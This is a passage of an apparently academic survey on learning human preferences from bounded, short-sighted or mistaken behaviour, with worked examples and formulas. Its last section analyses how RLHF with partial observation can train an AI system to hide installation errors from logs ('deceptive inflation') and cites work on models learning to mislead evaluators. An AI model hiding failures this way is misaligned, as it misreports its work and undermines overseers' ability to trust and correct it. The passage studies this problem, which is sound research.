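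In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of human moves. The best comparable figure for an existing method was 43.8%, but that method varies how the search explores and is not a Boltzmann model. Chess is also a poor test of reward inference, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and learned the value of positions beforehand from a separate set of about 6 million moves.

The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed per move. The learner fitted each group separately and had no information about which group should think longer, so this is decent evidence that the budgets measure something real.

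### Planning in chunks

People also save effort by reusing things they already know how to do. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because they are used to choosing between taxis and walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster, but it never occurs to them. A learner that assumes the person considered every option might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

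In Cundy and Filan's model, a person makes Boltzmann-rational choices between options, where an option can be a single step or a whole routine such as "drive to work". The learner sees only the steps, so it has to add up the probabilities of every way of dividing the path into options:

$$P(\text{path} \mid r) = \sum_{\text{divisions}} \; \prod_{k} \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_k, o_k)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta Q(s_k, o')}}$$

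Here $o_k$ is the $k$-th option in a division and $s_k$ is where it starts. If a routine isn't certain to produce the observed steps, the learner also multiplies by the probability that it does. The number of divisions grows quickly with the length of the path. If any stretch of the path could be a routine, a path of 10 steps has 512 divisions and one of 20 steps has more than 500,000.

Their simulated taxi driver moves around a five-by-five grid in which some squares are pleasant to drive through. The driver knows a few routes well and takes them even when they aren't the best way to the destination. After five trips, the hierarchical learner gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, out of millions of candidates, and the standard learner gave it less than 0.03. The hierarchical learner started without the driver's routes but with a short list of places they might lead to. In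 a related test where the hierarchical learner was given the routes, the standard learner gave the true reward function a lower and lower probability as it observed more trips.

The gain was smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The learner saw the first few clicks and had to tell the target from another article at the same distance. Adding routines such as "get to the United States page" raised accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A model with routines for reaching about 150 such pages fitted best. However, Cundy and Filan left out every game in which the player used the back button, which are the games where players realised they had made a mistake.

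### The price of paying attention

Limited planning concerns how far people think ahead. People can also miss things that are right in front of them, such as an error in the middle of a long answer. Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in 2003, treats this as a choice about how much information to buy. Let ω be the relevant facts about the options and $a$ the choice. The person maximises

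$$\mathbb{E}[u(a, \omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a)$$

where $u$ is the value of the choice, κ is the price of information, and the mutual information $I$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the facts. Picking without looking makes $I$ zero and costs nothing. If the person pays any attention at all, the solution is

$$P(a \mid \omega) \propto \bar{P}(a)\, e^{u(a, \omega)/\kappa}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/κ and an extra factor $\bar{P}(a)$, how often the person picks $a$ on average. This factor works like a habit, but it depends on what the person expects and how hard it is to check those expectations.

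Suppose a labeller expects the first of two answers to be better 80% of the time, and picking the better one is worth 1 to them. If κ = 1, their best policy is to pick the first answer every time without reading either. If κ = 0.5, their best policy is to read a little, and they then pick the first answer 98% of the time when it is better and 53% of the time when it is worse. Under the plain Boltzmann formula with β = 2, they would pick the better answer 88% of the time, whichever answer that is. So limited attention can produce systematic bias as well as noise, even when the labeller follows their best policy.

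*Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses a simplified version of this model, in which every comparison has its own β and default leaning. It distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle error might get half the votes against a correct one. A Boltzmann learner would then give the two answers the same reward, although the error may matter a great deal to the voters.

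A learner can get the ranking wrong even when most people choose the better answer in each comparison. Suppose answer A is best, B second and C worst. A is long and technical, so people prefer it to each of the others only 60% of the time. B and C are short and easy to compare, and 88% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits all three percentages using one reward per answer. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This puts B first because the model attributes B's large margin over C entirely to a difference in reward, when part of it comes from how easy the two are to compare.

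More labels of the same kind won't help, because they only make the learner more certain of this ranking. Even when the learner knows how attentive people are, it needs more labels when they are less attentive. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows as 1/β², so halving β requires about four times as many.

The paper looks for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single reward, the log odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log odds of A over C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the discrepancy was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008). But it was tiny, and it was no longer significant when the analysis counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling people with different tastes would also produce a discrepancy, so the result is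 only weak evidence about attention.

In a second dataset, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answer was known, and people's sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The paper recommends recording response times to separate close comparisons from hidden differences. This experiment can't show whether that would work, because it varied the size of the difference but not how well hidden it was, and people may well be slow both when a difference is small and when it is hidden.

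### Changing what people attend to

A learner that chooses its own questions can make limited attention less of a problem. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns from demonstrations how to carry coffee. The person keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. A standard learner would conclude that the person doesn't care how close it gets.

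Their robot uses earlier methods to work out which features the person neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Then it asks the person to compare pairs of movements while focusing on the distance to people. In its model of the person's answer, the robot gives each feature its own β and sets β to zero for every feature it didn't mention.

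In simulations, discarding the misleading estimates improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding them and instructing participants where to look each improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the two worked better together. The instruction also reduced the reported workload. However, the researchers told participants what to want and specified for the robot which feature had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify the neglected feature from real demonstrations.

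Directing attention has drawbacks. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the instruction helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. Someone who looks only at the distance to people reveals nothing about how important that distance is compared with spilling coffee on the laptop. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the feature named in the instruction.

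Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes for a user to accept or reject, such as edits to code. The user may reject a good change because it is too large to check. In their model,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\Delta V - \rho\, g(d))}}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the change improves things for the user, $d$ is the size of the change, $g(d)$ is how hard a change of that size is to check, and ρ is how much this difficulty discourages the user. In this formula κ measures how decisive the user is, so a higher κ means fewer mistakes, whereas a higher price of information means more.

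Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and $g(d) = d^2$. The user accepts a rewrite of size 3 that is worth 4 to them with a probability of 38%. If the assistant splits it into three patches of size 1, each worth a third as much, the user accepts each with a probability of 70%. If the user rejects the full rewrite, a learner that ignores the difficulty of checking would conclude that the user prefers the old code.

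An assistant can learn ρ by watching which changes the user rejects. It learns little from tiny changes, which anyone can check easily, or from enormous ones, which the user will almost certainly reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative size is one that the user will probably reject. If the value of a change equals its size and the other settings stay the same, that size is slightly above 3, and the user accepts such a change only about 17% of the time.

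Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that considers what it would learn from each response. When changes were hard to check, it reached the user's preferred outcome in 51.5% of simulated runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned about the user in the same way but looked only one step ahead. When checking was easier, the first planner had no advantage. All the users were simulated and followed the formula exactly, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of difficulty probably depends on the task.

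### Can thinking costs explain anything?

Resource rationality rules out almost nothing if we can penalise thinking in any way we like, because for any reward function, we can invent penalties that make the observed behaviour the best available. For example, someone who eats at the noodle shop every night may love noodles, or may find it tiring to consider anything else.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes this precise for comparisons. If β can differ freely between pairs, any reward function that ranks the more popular option higher in every pair fits perfectly, even if nobody has a default leaning. The learner can then tell which option is better but not by how much, and it needs the size of the difference whenever it has to trade one thing off against another.

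One reply is to allow only a few kinds of limits on planning and attention, and hold them fixed across situations. For example, a search budget is a single number that must fit a person's behaviour in both easy and hard mazes. This makes the model testable, but the inferred preferences then depend on choosing the right kind of search.

Researchers can also check the inferred limits on planning and attention against evidence other than people's choices. In chess, inferred planning budgets are more believable if they rise with the time players are allowed than if they only improve the model's fit. Callaway and colleagues could see from people's clicks what they had considered.

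The most convincing reply is to make the decision easier and see whether people's choices change, for example by giving them more time, splitting a large edit into small ones, or pointing out the error in an answer. If their choices change, they had probably missed something, but if they still choose the noodle shop after someone has read them the cafe's reviews, they probably like noodles. Such tests are practical for a company that pays its labellers, but much less so for a learner that only has records of past choices.

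Even after a successful experiment, the designer has to decide whether a person's quick choice or careful choice shows what they want when the two differ. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses the careful choice, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. This assumption seems reasonable when someone is checking a chatbot's answer for errors, but it is less obviously right when someone talks themselves out of a restaurant they would have enjoyed.

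## How can values be inferred from myopic or time-inconsistent people?

People can think a decision through and still give later rewards too little weight. Someone who skips the gym may not care about being fit, or may care a great deal but put little weight on benefits that are months away. A learner needs an accurate model of how people weigh delayed rewards to distinguish these two cases.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

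Three models of delay are easy to confuse. Each multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ days by a weight $d(t)$.

| Model | Weight $d(t)$ |
|---|---|
| Low discount factor | $\gamma^t$, with γ well below 1 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $1/(1 + kt)$ |
| Short planning horizon | 1 up to day $n$, then 0 |

An exponential discounter with discount factor γ reduces a reward's value by the same fraction for each extra day of delay. A hyperbolic discounter reduces it by a larger fraction for early days than for later ones. With a hyperbolic discount rate of $k = 0.2$ per day, a reward tomorrow is worth 83% of its immediate value, and a reward in 30 days is worth 14%. An exponential discounter who also values tomorrow's reward at 83% would value the reward in 30 days at only 0.4%.

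Hyperbolic discounting explains why someone might prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, but \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. With $k = 0.2$, the distant payments are worth

$$\frac{110}{1 + 0.2 \times 31} = 15.3 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{100}{1 + 0.2 \times 30} = 14.3$$

so the person waits for the \$110. When the \$100 is available today, it is worth the full 100, and \$110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7. The preference flips five days before the smaller payment, when both are worth 50.

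An exponential discounter never reverses their preference, because each extra day of waiting multiplies the value by the same factor, γ. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property. A short planning horizon also causes reversals, but they can be in the opposite direction. Someone who plans exactly 30 days ahead picks the \$100 at first, because the \$110 comes too late for them to consider. A day later, both rewards are within 30 days, and they pick the \$110.

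### Naive and sophisticated people

If people's preferences change over time, their behaviour depends on whether they expect the change. A naive person assumes their future self will want what they want now, while a sophisticated person predicts what their future self will want and plans around it.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$ per step, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

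$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has paid and is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Evans and colleagues build both types into the Boltzmann formula. Let $U(s,a,d)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, as judged by someone who is $d$ steps away from it:

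$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta U(s,a,d)}, \qquad U(s,a,d) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[U(s',a',d+1)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person draws $a'$ from $P(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$, as if they will evaluate that choice the way they do now. A sophisticated person draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, which reflects how they will evaluate the choice when they reach $s'$. Both actually act with $d = 0$, so only the sophisticated person's prediction is correct.

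### A walk past the doughnut shop

In Evans and colleagues' grid town, Alice ends up in a doughnut shop on her way to the vegetarian cafe, while Beth takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

For example, suppose the cafe is five minutes away, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. Another branch of the same shop is two minutes away in the opposite direction. A six-minute route to the cafe avoids both shops. Let $k = 1$ per minute, and let $V$ be the value of the cafe and $D$ the value of a doughnut.

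If Alice is naive, she sets off for the cafe when its discounted value, $V/6$, is more than that of a doughnut from the nearer branch, $D/3$. At the door of the shop on her route, a doughnut is worth $D$ and the cafe, two minutes further on, is worth $V/3$, so she gives in if $V$ is less than $3D$. Her walk therefore implies that she values the cafe two to three times as much as a doughnut, even though she ate a doughnut.

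If Beth is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the direct route when $V$ is below $3D$. She takes the detour if $V/7$ is more than $D/3$, which means $V$ is more than about 2.33 times $D$.

| Observed walk | Learner assumes no discounting | Learner assumes naive | Learner assumes sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cafe, stops for a doughnut | Must be a mistake | Cafe is worth 2 to 3 doughnuts | Must be a mistake |
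| Takes the detour to the cafe | Must be a mistake | Must be a mistake | Cafe is worth 2.33 to 3 doughnuts |
| Walks past the shop to the cafe | Cafe is worth more than 1 doughnut | More than 3 | More than 3 |

The learner that assumes no discounting can't explain Alice's walk, because someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch.

Evans and colleagues' learner starts with a uniform prior over the columns and infers which one applies along with everything else. Their model also splits each meal's reward into a part received on arrival and a part received one step later, so a doughnut can be tempting and still be a bad choice overall.

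In their most striking example, one person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A learner that assumes the person is consistent infers a preference for doughnuts. But Evans and colleagues' learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because one of the walks was a detour like Beth's.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues showed these three walks to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people it should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, since nearly everyone would then have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

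In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 other people to explain Alice's walk in their own words, without showing them the earlier walks. These people mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one branch of the shop more than the other. The model also ranked temptation lower without the earlier walks. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the cafe's value falls within a narrow range, and a Bayesian learner gives less probability to explanations that need such a coincidence.

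These experiments test whether the model interprets behaviour as people do. They can't show that either interpretation is right, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

### Procrastination and unexplored options

The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, applies the same approach to procrastination. In its example, the effort of doing a task subtracts 1 from a person's utility, and each day of delay reduces the reward for finishing by 0.1. The person waits eight days and does the task on the last possible day.

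Suppose the reward starts at 4 and the person is naive with $k = 2$. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. They wait, expecting to work tomorrow, and make the same calculation the next morning. On the last day the reward has fallen to 3.2, and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is still better than giving up.

With two days left, a learner that assumed consistency gave a probability of 0.005 that the person would do the task at the last minute. A learner that allowed for naive discounting gave about 0.2. When the person did finish, the first learner's estimate of the noise in their choices suddenly became extremely high, because noise was its explanation for why they had passed up a good option so many times. The second learner raised its estimate of the reward and barely changed its estimate of the noise.

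The book also models people with a short planning horizon, who act as if everything ends in a few steps. Someone repeatedly chooses between chocolate, which they know, and a box that they think has a 30% chance of always containing champagne and is otherwise always empty. Champagne is worth 20 to them. If they have $N$ choices left and plan perfectly, they stick with chocolate only if its value $c$ satisfies

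$$c \geq \frac{6N}{0.3N + 0.7}$$

With ten choices left, that means chocolate is worth at least 16.2, because opening the box once could improve the nine choices after it. Someone who plans only one step ahead ignores this later benefit and sticks with chocolate whenever it is worth at least 6. A learner that wrongly assumes perfect planning would therefore greatly overestimate how much this person likes chocolate. It could make the same mistake about anyone who always orders the same dish.

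### What behaviour cannot identify

In these examples, the learner knew a lot about the rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate ask what it can infer without that knowledge, even if it has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts future rewards.

Boltzmann-rational choices depend only on differences in value, so adding a constant to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the choices the learner observes. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only ambiguity for naive and sophisticated people, so the learner can determine the reward function up to one free number per state.

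That is harmless if the learner is only used to predict the same person in the same environment, but not if it is used to work out what a more patient version of the person would do. Suppose someone goes to a dance class on 73% of the evenings it is on, and counts tomorrow's rewards at half. With β = 1, that rate implies the class is worth 1 to them. They may dislike the class (−1) and feel great the next day (+4), or enjoy it (+3) and ache the next day (−4). Both add up to 1 with the discount. Without it, the first is worth +3 and the second −1, so a helpful assistant should encourage the class in the first case and discourage it in the second.

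Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any task of limited length. For every reward function in such a task, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter who weights the next step differently. The theorem applies even when the person discounts exponentially and the learner wants to use a different γ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the separate question of how much damage a learner does by assuming the wrong discount function.

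### Offering the choice earlier

Observing choices at several delays helps a learner identify how someone discounts future rewards. Someone who takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow could be a hyperbolic discounter with any $k$ above 0.1 or an exponential discounter with γ below 0.91. If the learner delays both payments by the same number of days and finds that the preference flips at five days, it can rule out exponential discounting and, if the discounting is hyperbolic, infer that $k$ is 0.2.

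The dancer's case is similar. Suppose they have to decide a month in advance, with $k = 1$ per day. If they dislike the class but feel great afterwards, booking is worth −1/31 + 4/32 = 0.09. If they enjoy it but ache, it is worth 3/31 − 4/32 = −0.03. The sign now differs, but the values are so small that with β = 1, the person would book 52% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. Telling the cases apart could take a couple of thousand answers. The learner also has to assume that the class is equally enjoyable whether or not the person booked ahead. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows the reward to depend on booking too, so it still applies when advance choices are possible.

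Commitment choices are more revealing, because paying for commitment is good evidence of inconsistency. People pay personal trainers to get them out of bed at 6 a.m., which would be pointless if they could rely on themselves to get up. In the gym example, a sophisticated person would pay up to 1 for a contract that forces them to exercise, because the plan is worth 1 to them at the start and they would otherwise get 0. A naive person would pay nothing, because they expect to exercise anyway, so not paying is only weak evidence of consistency.

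Some people may reverse their preferences without being impatient. Suppose a perfectly patient person can only guess at future rewards, and the variance of their guesses grows in proportion to the delay. If they expect rewards to average zero and follow Bayes' rule, they will shrink each guess by a factor of $1/(1 + \alpha t)$, where α measures how quickly the guesses get worse. This factor is the same as the formula for hyperbolic discounting. Such a person has no self-control problem and no interest in commitment, and better information about the future would make them look more patient.

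### Which preference should the learner serve?

The gym-goer wants to exercise at the start, but once she is at the gym she wants to go home. Even a learner with a perfect model of her would need to be told which of these preferences to favor.

The learner could serve whatever she wants at the moment. This avoids overruling anyone, and it gives weight to her wish to go home at the moment when she would have to do the exercise. But an assistant that followed this rule would help her buy the membership and then help her avoid using it. It would also keep bringing cigarettes to the smoker who wants to quit.

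Another option is to serve her long-run preference by removing the discounting. The full plan is then worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so she should exercise. Evans and colleagues take this approach when they treat undiscounted rewards as the preferences to infer. One argument for it is that a hyperbolic discounter already agrees when the choice is far enough away, because one more day makes little difference to a reward that is a year off. The approach is also convincing if discounting comes from poor forecasts, since the person never wanted the future to count for less. It is less convincing if the person does care more about the near future. For example, a 90-year-old who wants to travel this year rather than next isn't making a mistake. The learner may also be unable to infer the undiscounted preference from behaviour, because of the ambiguity in the reward function.

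A third view is that the learner should serve the preference a person endorses on reflection. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* offers one way to model this, with a fast, impulsive system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. In its example, system 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 carries a penalty of ψ times the value system 1 gives up, so the person chooses kale today only if ψ is at most 2. Overriding system 1 is easier in advance because system 1 discounts the future more steeply. If system 1 weights tomorrow's value at 60% and system 2 at 99%, the person will order kale for tomorrow as long as ψ is at most 3.3.

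The paper argues that hyperbolic models leave open which day's self should count, whereas here system 2's values give a clear answer. But this assumes that system 2's values are the person's true ones, and someone might sincerely disapprove of every doughnut they eat and still have a worse life without them.

Reflective endorsement seems the best target when there is evidence of it beyond a stated resolution. The smoker who buys nicotine patches and throws away his cigarettes has given something up to keep his later self from smoking. But he did so at a particular moment and may buy more cigarettes tomorrow, so someone who favours momentary preferences could count his wish to quit as just another one.

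An assistant could try to avoid taking sides by warning people about their inconsistency. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) point out that awareness campaigns could help increase saving if sophisticated people always saved more than naive ones. In the gym example, a warning would save the woman the membership fee, but she still wouldn't exercise.

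## What if people act on false beliefs?

Someone with steady preferences and plenty of time to think can still choose badly if they are wrong about the facts. A vegetarian might turn down a soup she would love because she wrongly thinks it contains meat.

A choice reflects how much reward a person expects, and that depends on what they believe. If $b(s)$ is the probability that they give to state $s$, the Boltzmann formula becomes

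$$P(a \mid b) \propto e^{\beta \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)}$$

Suppose the soup is worth 3 to the vegetarian if it is meat-free and −5 if it isn't, and a sandwich is worth 1. The soup is meat-free, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains meat. She therefore expects the soup to be worth −1, and with β = 1 she picks the sandwich 88% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the soup is meat-free will infer that the sandwich is worth 2 more to her than the soup, when the soup is actually worth 2 more. Changing β doesn't help, because at any positive β the learner infers that she prefers whatever she picks more often.

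### What people can be wrong about

The vegetarian is wrong about the current state of the world. People can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions, which an MDP represents with transition probabilities. Some people turn the thermostat up to 28°C because they think this will warm a cold room to 20°C sooner. Ordinary heating is either on or off, so the higher setting doesn't help, and a learner that assumes they know this will infer that they like a room at 28°C.

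People who judge an AI system's work can be wrong about what the system did. A programmer might approve a change to their code because they believe it passed tests that the system never ran.

These errors call for different remedies. Reading out the ingredients corrects a mistake about the soup. A mistake about thermostats affects what people do every cold evening, so a learner has many chances to detect it. Mistakes about an AI system's work are the most worrying for RLHF, because the system influences what its evaluators see, and training rewards it for what they believe it did.

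### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Instead of assuming that people know the facts, a learner can infer their beliefs along with their goals. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for this. It resembles the one in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), which models how people interpret each other's behaviour. Write $g$ for the goal and $b$, $s$ and $a$ for the whole sequences of beliefs, states and actions, with a subscript for a single time step. Then

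$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g) \sum_{s} P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(b_t \mid s_t)\,P(a_t \mid g, b_{t-1})\,P(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t-1})$$

The human model, $P(a_t \mid g, b_{t-1})$, depends on what the person believes rather than on the true state. The other terms describe how the world changes and how the person's beliefs change in response.

Suppose a noodle shop is round the corner from a cafe. A learner starts out thinking that a person is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to believe the noodle shop is open or closed. Someone who prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open walks past the cafe 90% of the time, and anyone else does so 10% of the time. If the person walks past, the probability that they prefer noodles rises to 0.83, and so does the probability that they think the shop is open.

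If they stop at the cafe instead, the probability that they prefer the cafe rises only to 0.64. A learner that assumed they knew the shop was open would put it at 0.9. Even if they stop at the cafe every day, the probability never exceeds 2/3 as long as their belief stays the same, because someone who prefers noodles but thinks the shop has closed would do the same. Watching where they eat after they have seen that the shop is open would help much more.

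*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* also considers the reverse case, where the person knows the state and the observer doesn't. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, and multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of each action the person takes, given that combination. If someone looking for their glasses goes straight to one of three closed drawers, the observer can infer that the glasses are probably in that drawer.

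### Learning how someone thinks the world works

A belief about how the world responds to actions carries over from one task to another. A learner can therefore study it in tasks where it already knows what the person wants, and use the result in tasks where it doesn't. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people are Boltzmann-rational under their own idea of the transition probabilities, $\hat T$:

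$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The learner is given $r$ for the practice tasks and looks for the $\hat T$ that makes the person's actions most probable. It can't learn $\hat T$ by recording what happens after each action, because the person expected something else to happen. So it fits $Q$ and $\hat T$ together, with a penalty for breaking the equation that links them.

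One practice task isn't enough. If someone always heads for the same corner of a grid, the learner can explain any move by supposing that the person expects every button to take them straight there. Practice tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $\hat T$ to outcomes that some action could really produce, which helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

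Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people who had mixed up the controls in a grid, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL failed to learn their rewards, while a learner that first worked out their beliefs from practice tasks recovered the rewards accurately. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

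The learner can also use $\hat T$ to correct someone's control of a machine. It infers what the person expected their action to do, then takes the action that has that effect. Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. Without assistance, they often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner found that their actions made more sense if they expected the game to run more slowly than it did.

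With assistance, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. The assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about the physics. The study didn't compare the assistance with just slowing the game down. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the real physics but plan with a simplified version to save effort. Because everyone had the same known goal, the study didn't test reward inference.

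The method needs practice tasks with known rewards, as calibrating β does. It also assumes that people's beliefs stay fixed, but players of a new game are usually learning how it works.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

When an AI system installs software or searches the web, it does much of its work out of the evaluator's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $s$ be the full sequence of states, $G(s)$ its total reward, and $o$ what the evaluator observes. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened and compares two pieces of work by their expected rewards:

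$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\hat G(o) - \hat G(o'))}}, \qquad \hat G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. As a result, if each sequence of states always produces the same observations, RLHF learns $\hat G$, which measures how good the work looks, and trains the system to maximise it.

For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average apparent reward. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the average underestimate. Then

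$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the best policy but is really worse. Then $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher under the new policy than under the best one, so overestimates must have gone up or underestimates must have gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", and prove that at least one must occur. Neither definition requires the system to intend to mislead anyone.

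Overjustification makes the evaluator better informed, but providing the information does more harm than good. For example, a PhD student might spend a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They illustrate both failures with a system that has installed graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The system can hide a failure by keeping error messages out of the log, which subtracts another 1. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the system stopped there, or that it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

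In case A, the installation works 50% of the time, and an evaluator who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case B, the installation works 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | True reward, case A | Apparent reward, case A | True reward, case B | Apparent reward, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
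| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, RLHF trains the system to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. RLHF would stop doing so only if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%. But suspicion can also do harm. In case B, the system should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the system to attempt an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it didn't hide a failure.

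These are toy examples with simulated evaluators, but similar problems occur with real people. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which evaluators with limited time or expertise overrated answers and programs.

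### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs recovers

If the learner knows that the evaluator thought the robot hand was grasping the ball, it can take the approval as evidence that grasping is good. Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy. When they gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four cases.

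The only failure was case A. The log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's feedback reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. Both are actually worth 10, but the feedback would be the same if success were worth 20 when the system was set to hide errors and 0 when it wasn't. A learner that settled on those values would still train the system to hide errors. Case B has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute their success there to luck.

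In another example, the system installs Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no trace in the log when it installs successfully. An evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy thinks there is a 50% chance that the system installed it, and values the work at 3.5 on average. The learner can work out from other, unambiguous logs that stopping after Python is worth 1, so Python with NumPy must be worth 6.

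In general, two return functions (which give the total reward of each sequence) produce the same feedback if they differ by a constant plus an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

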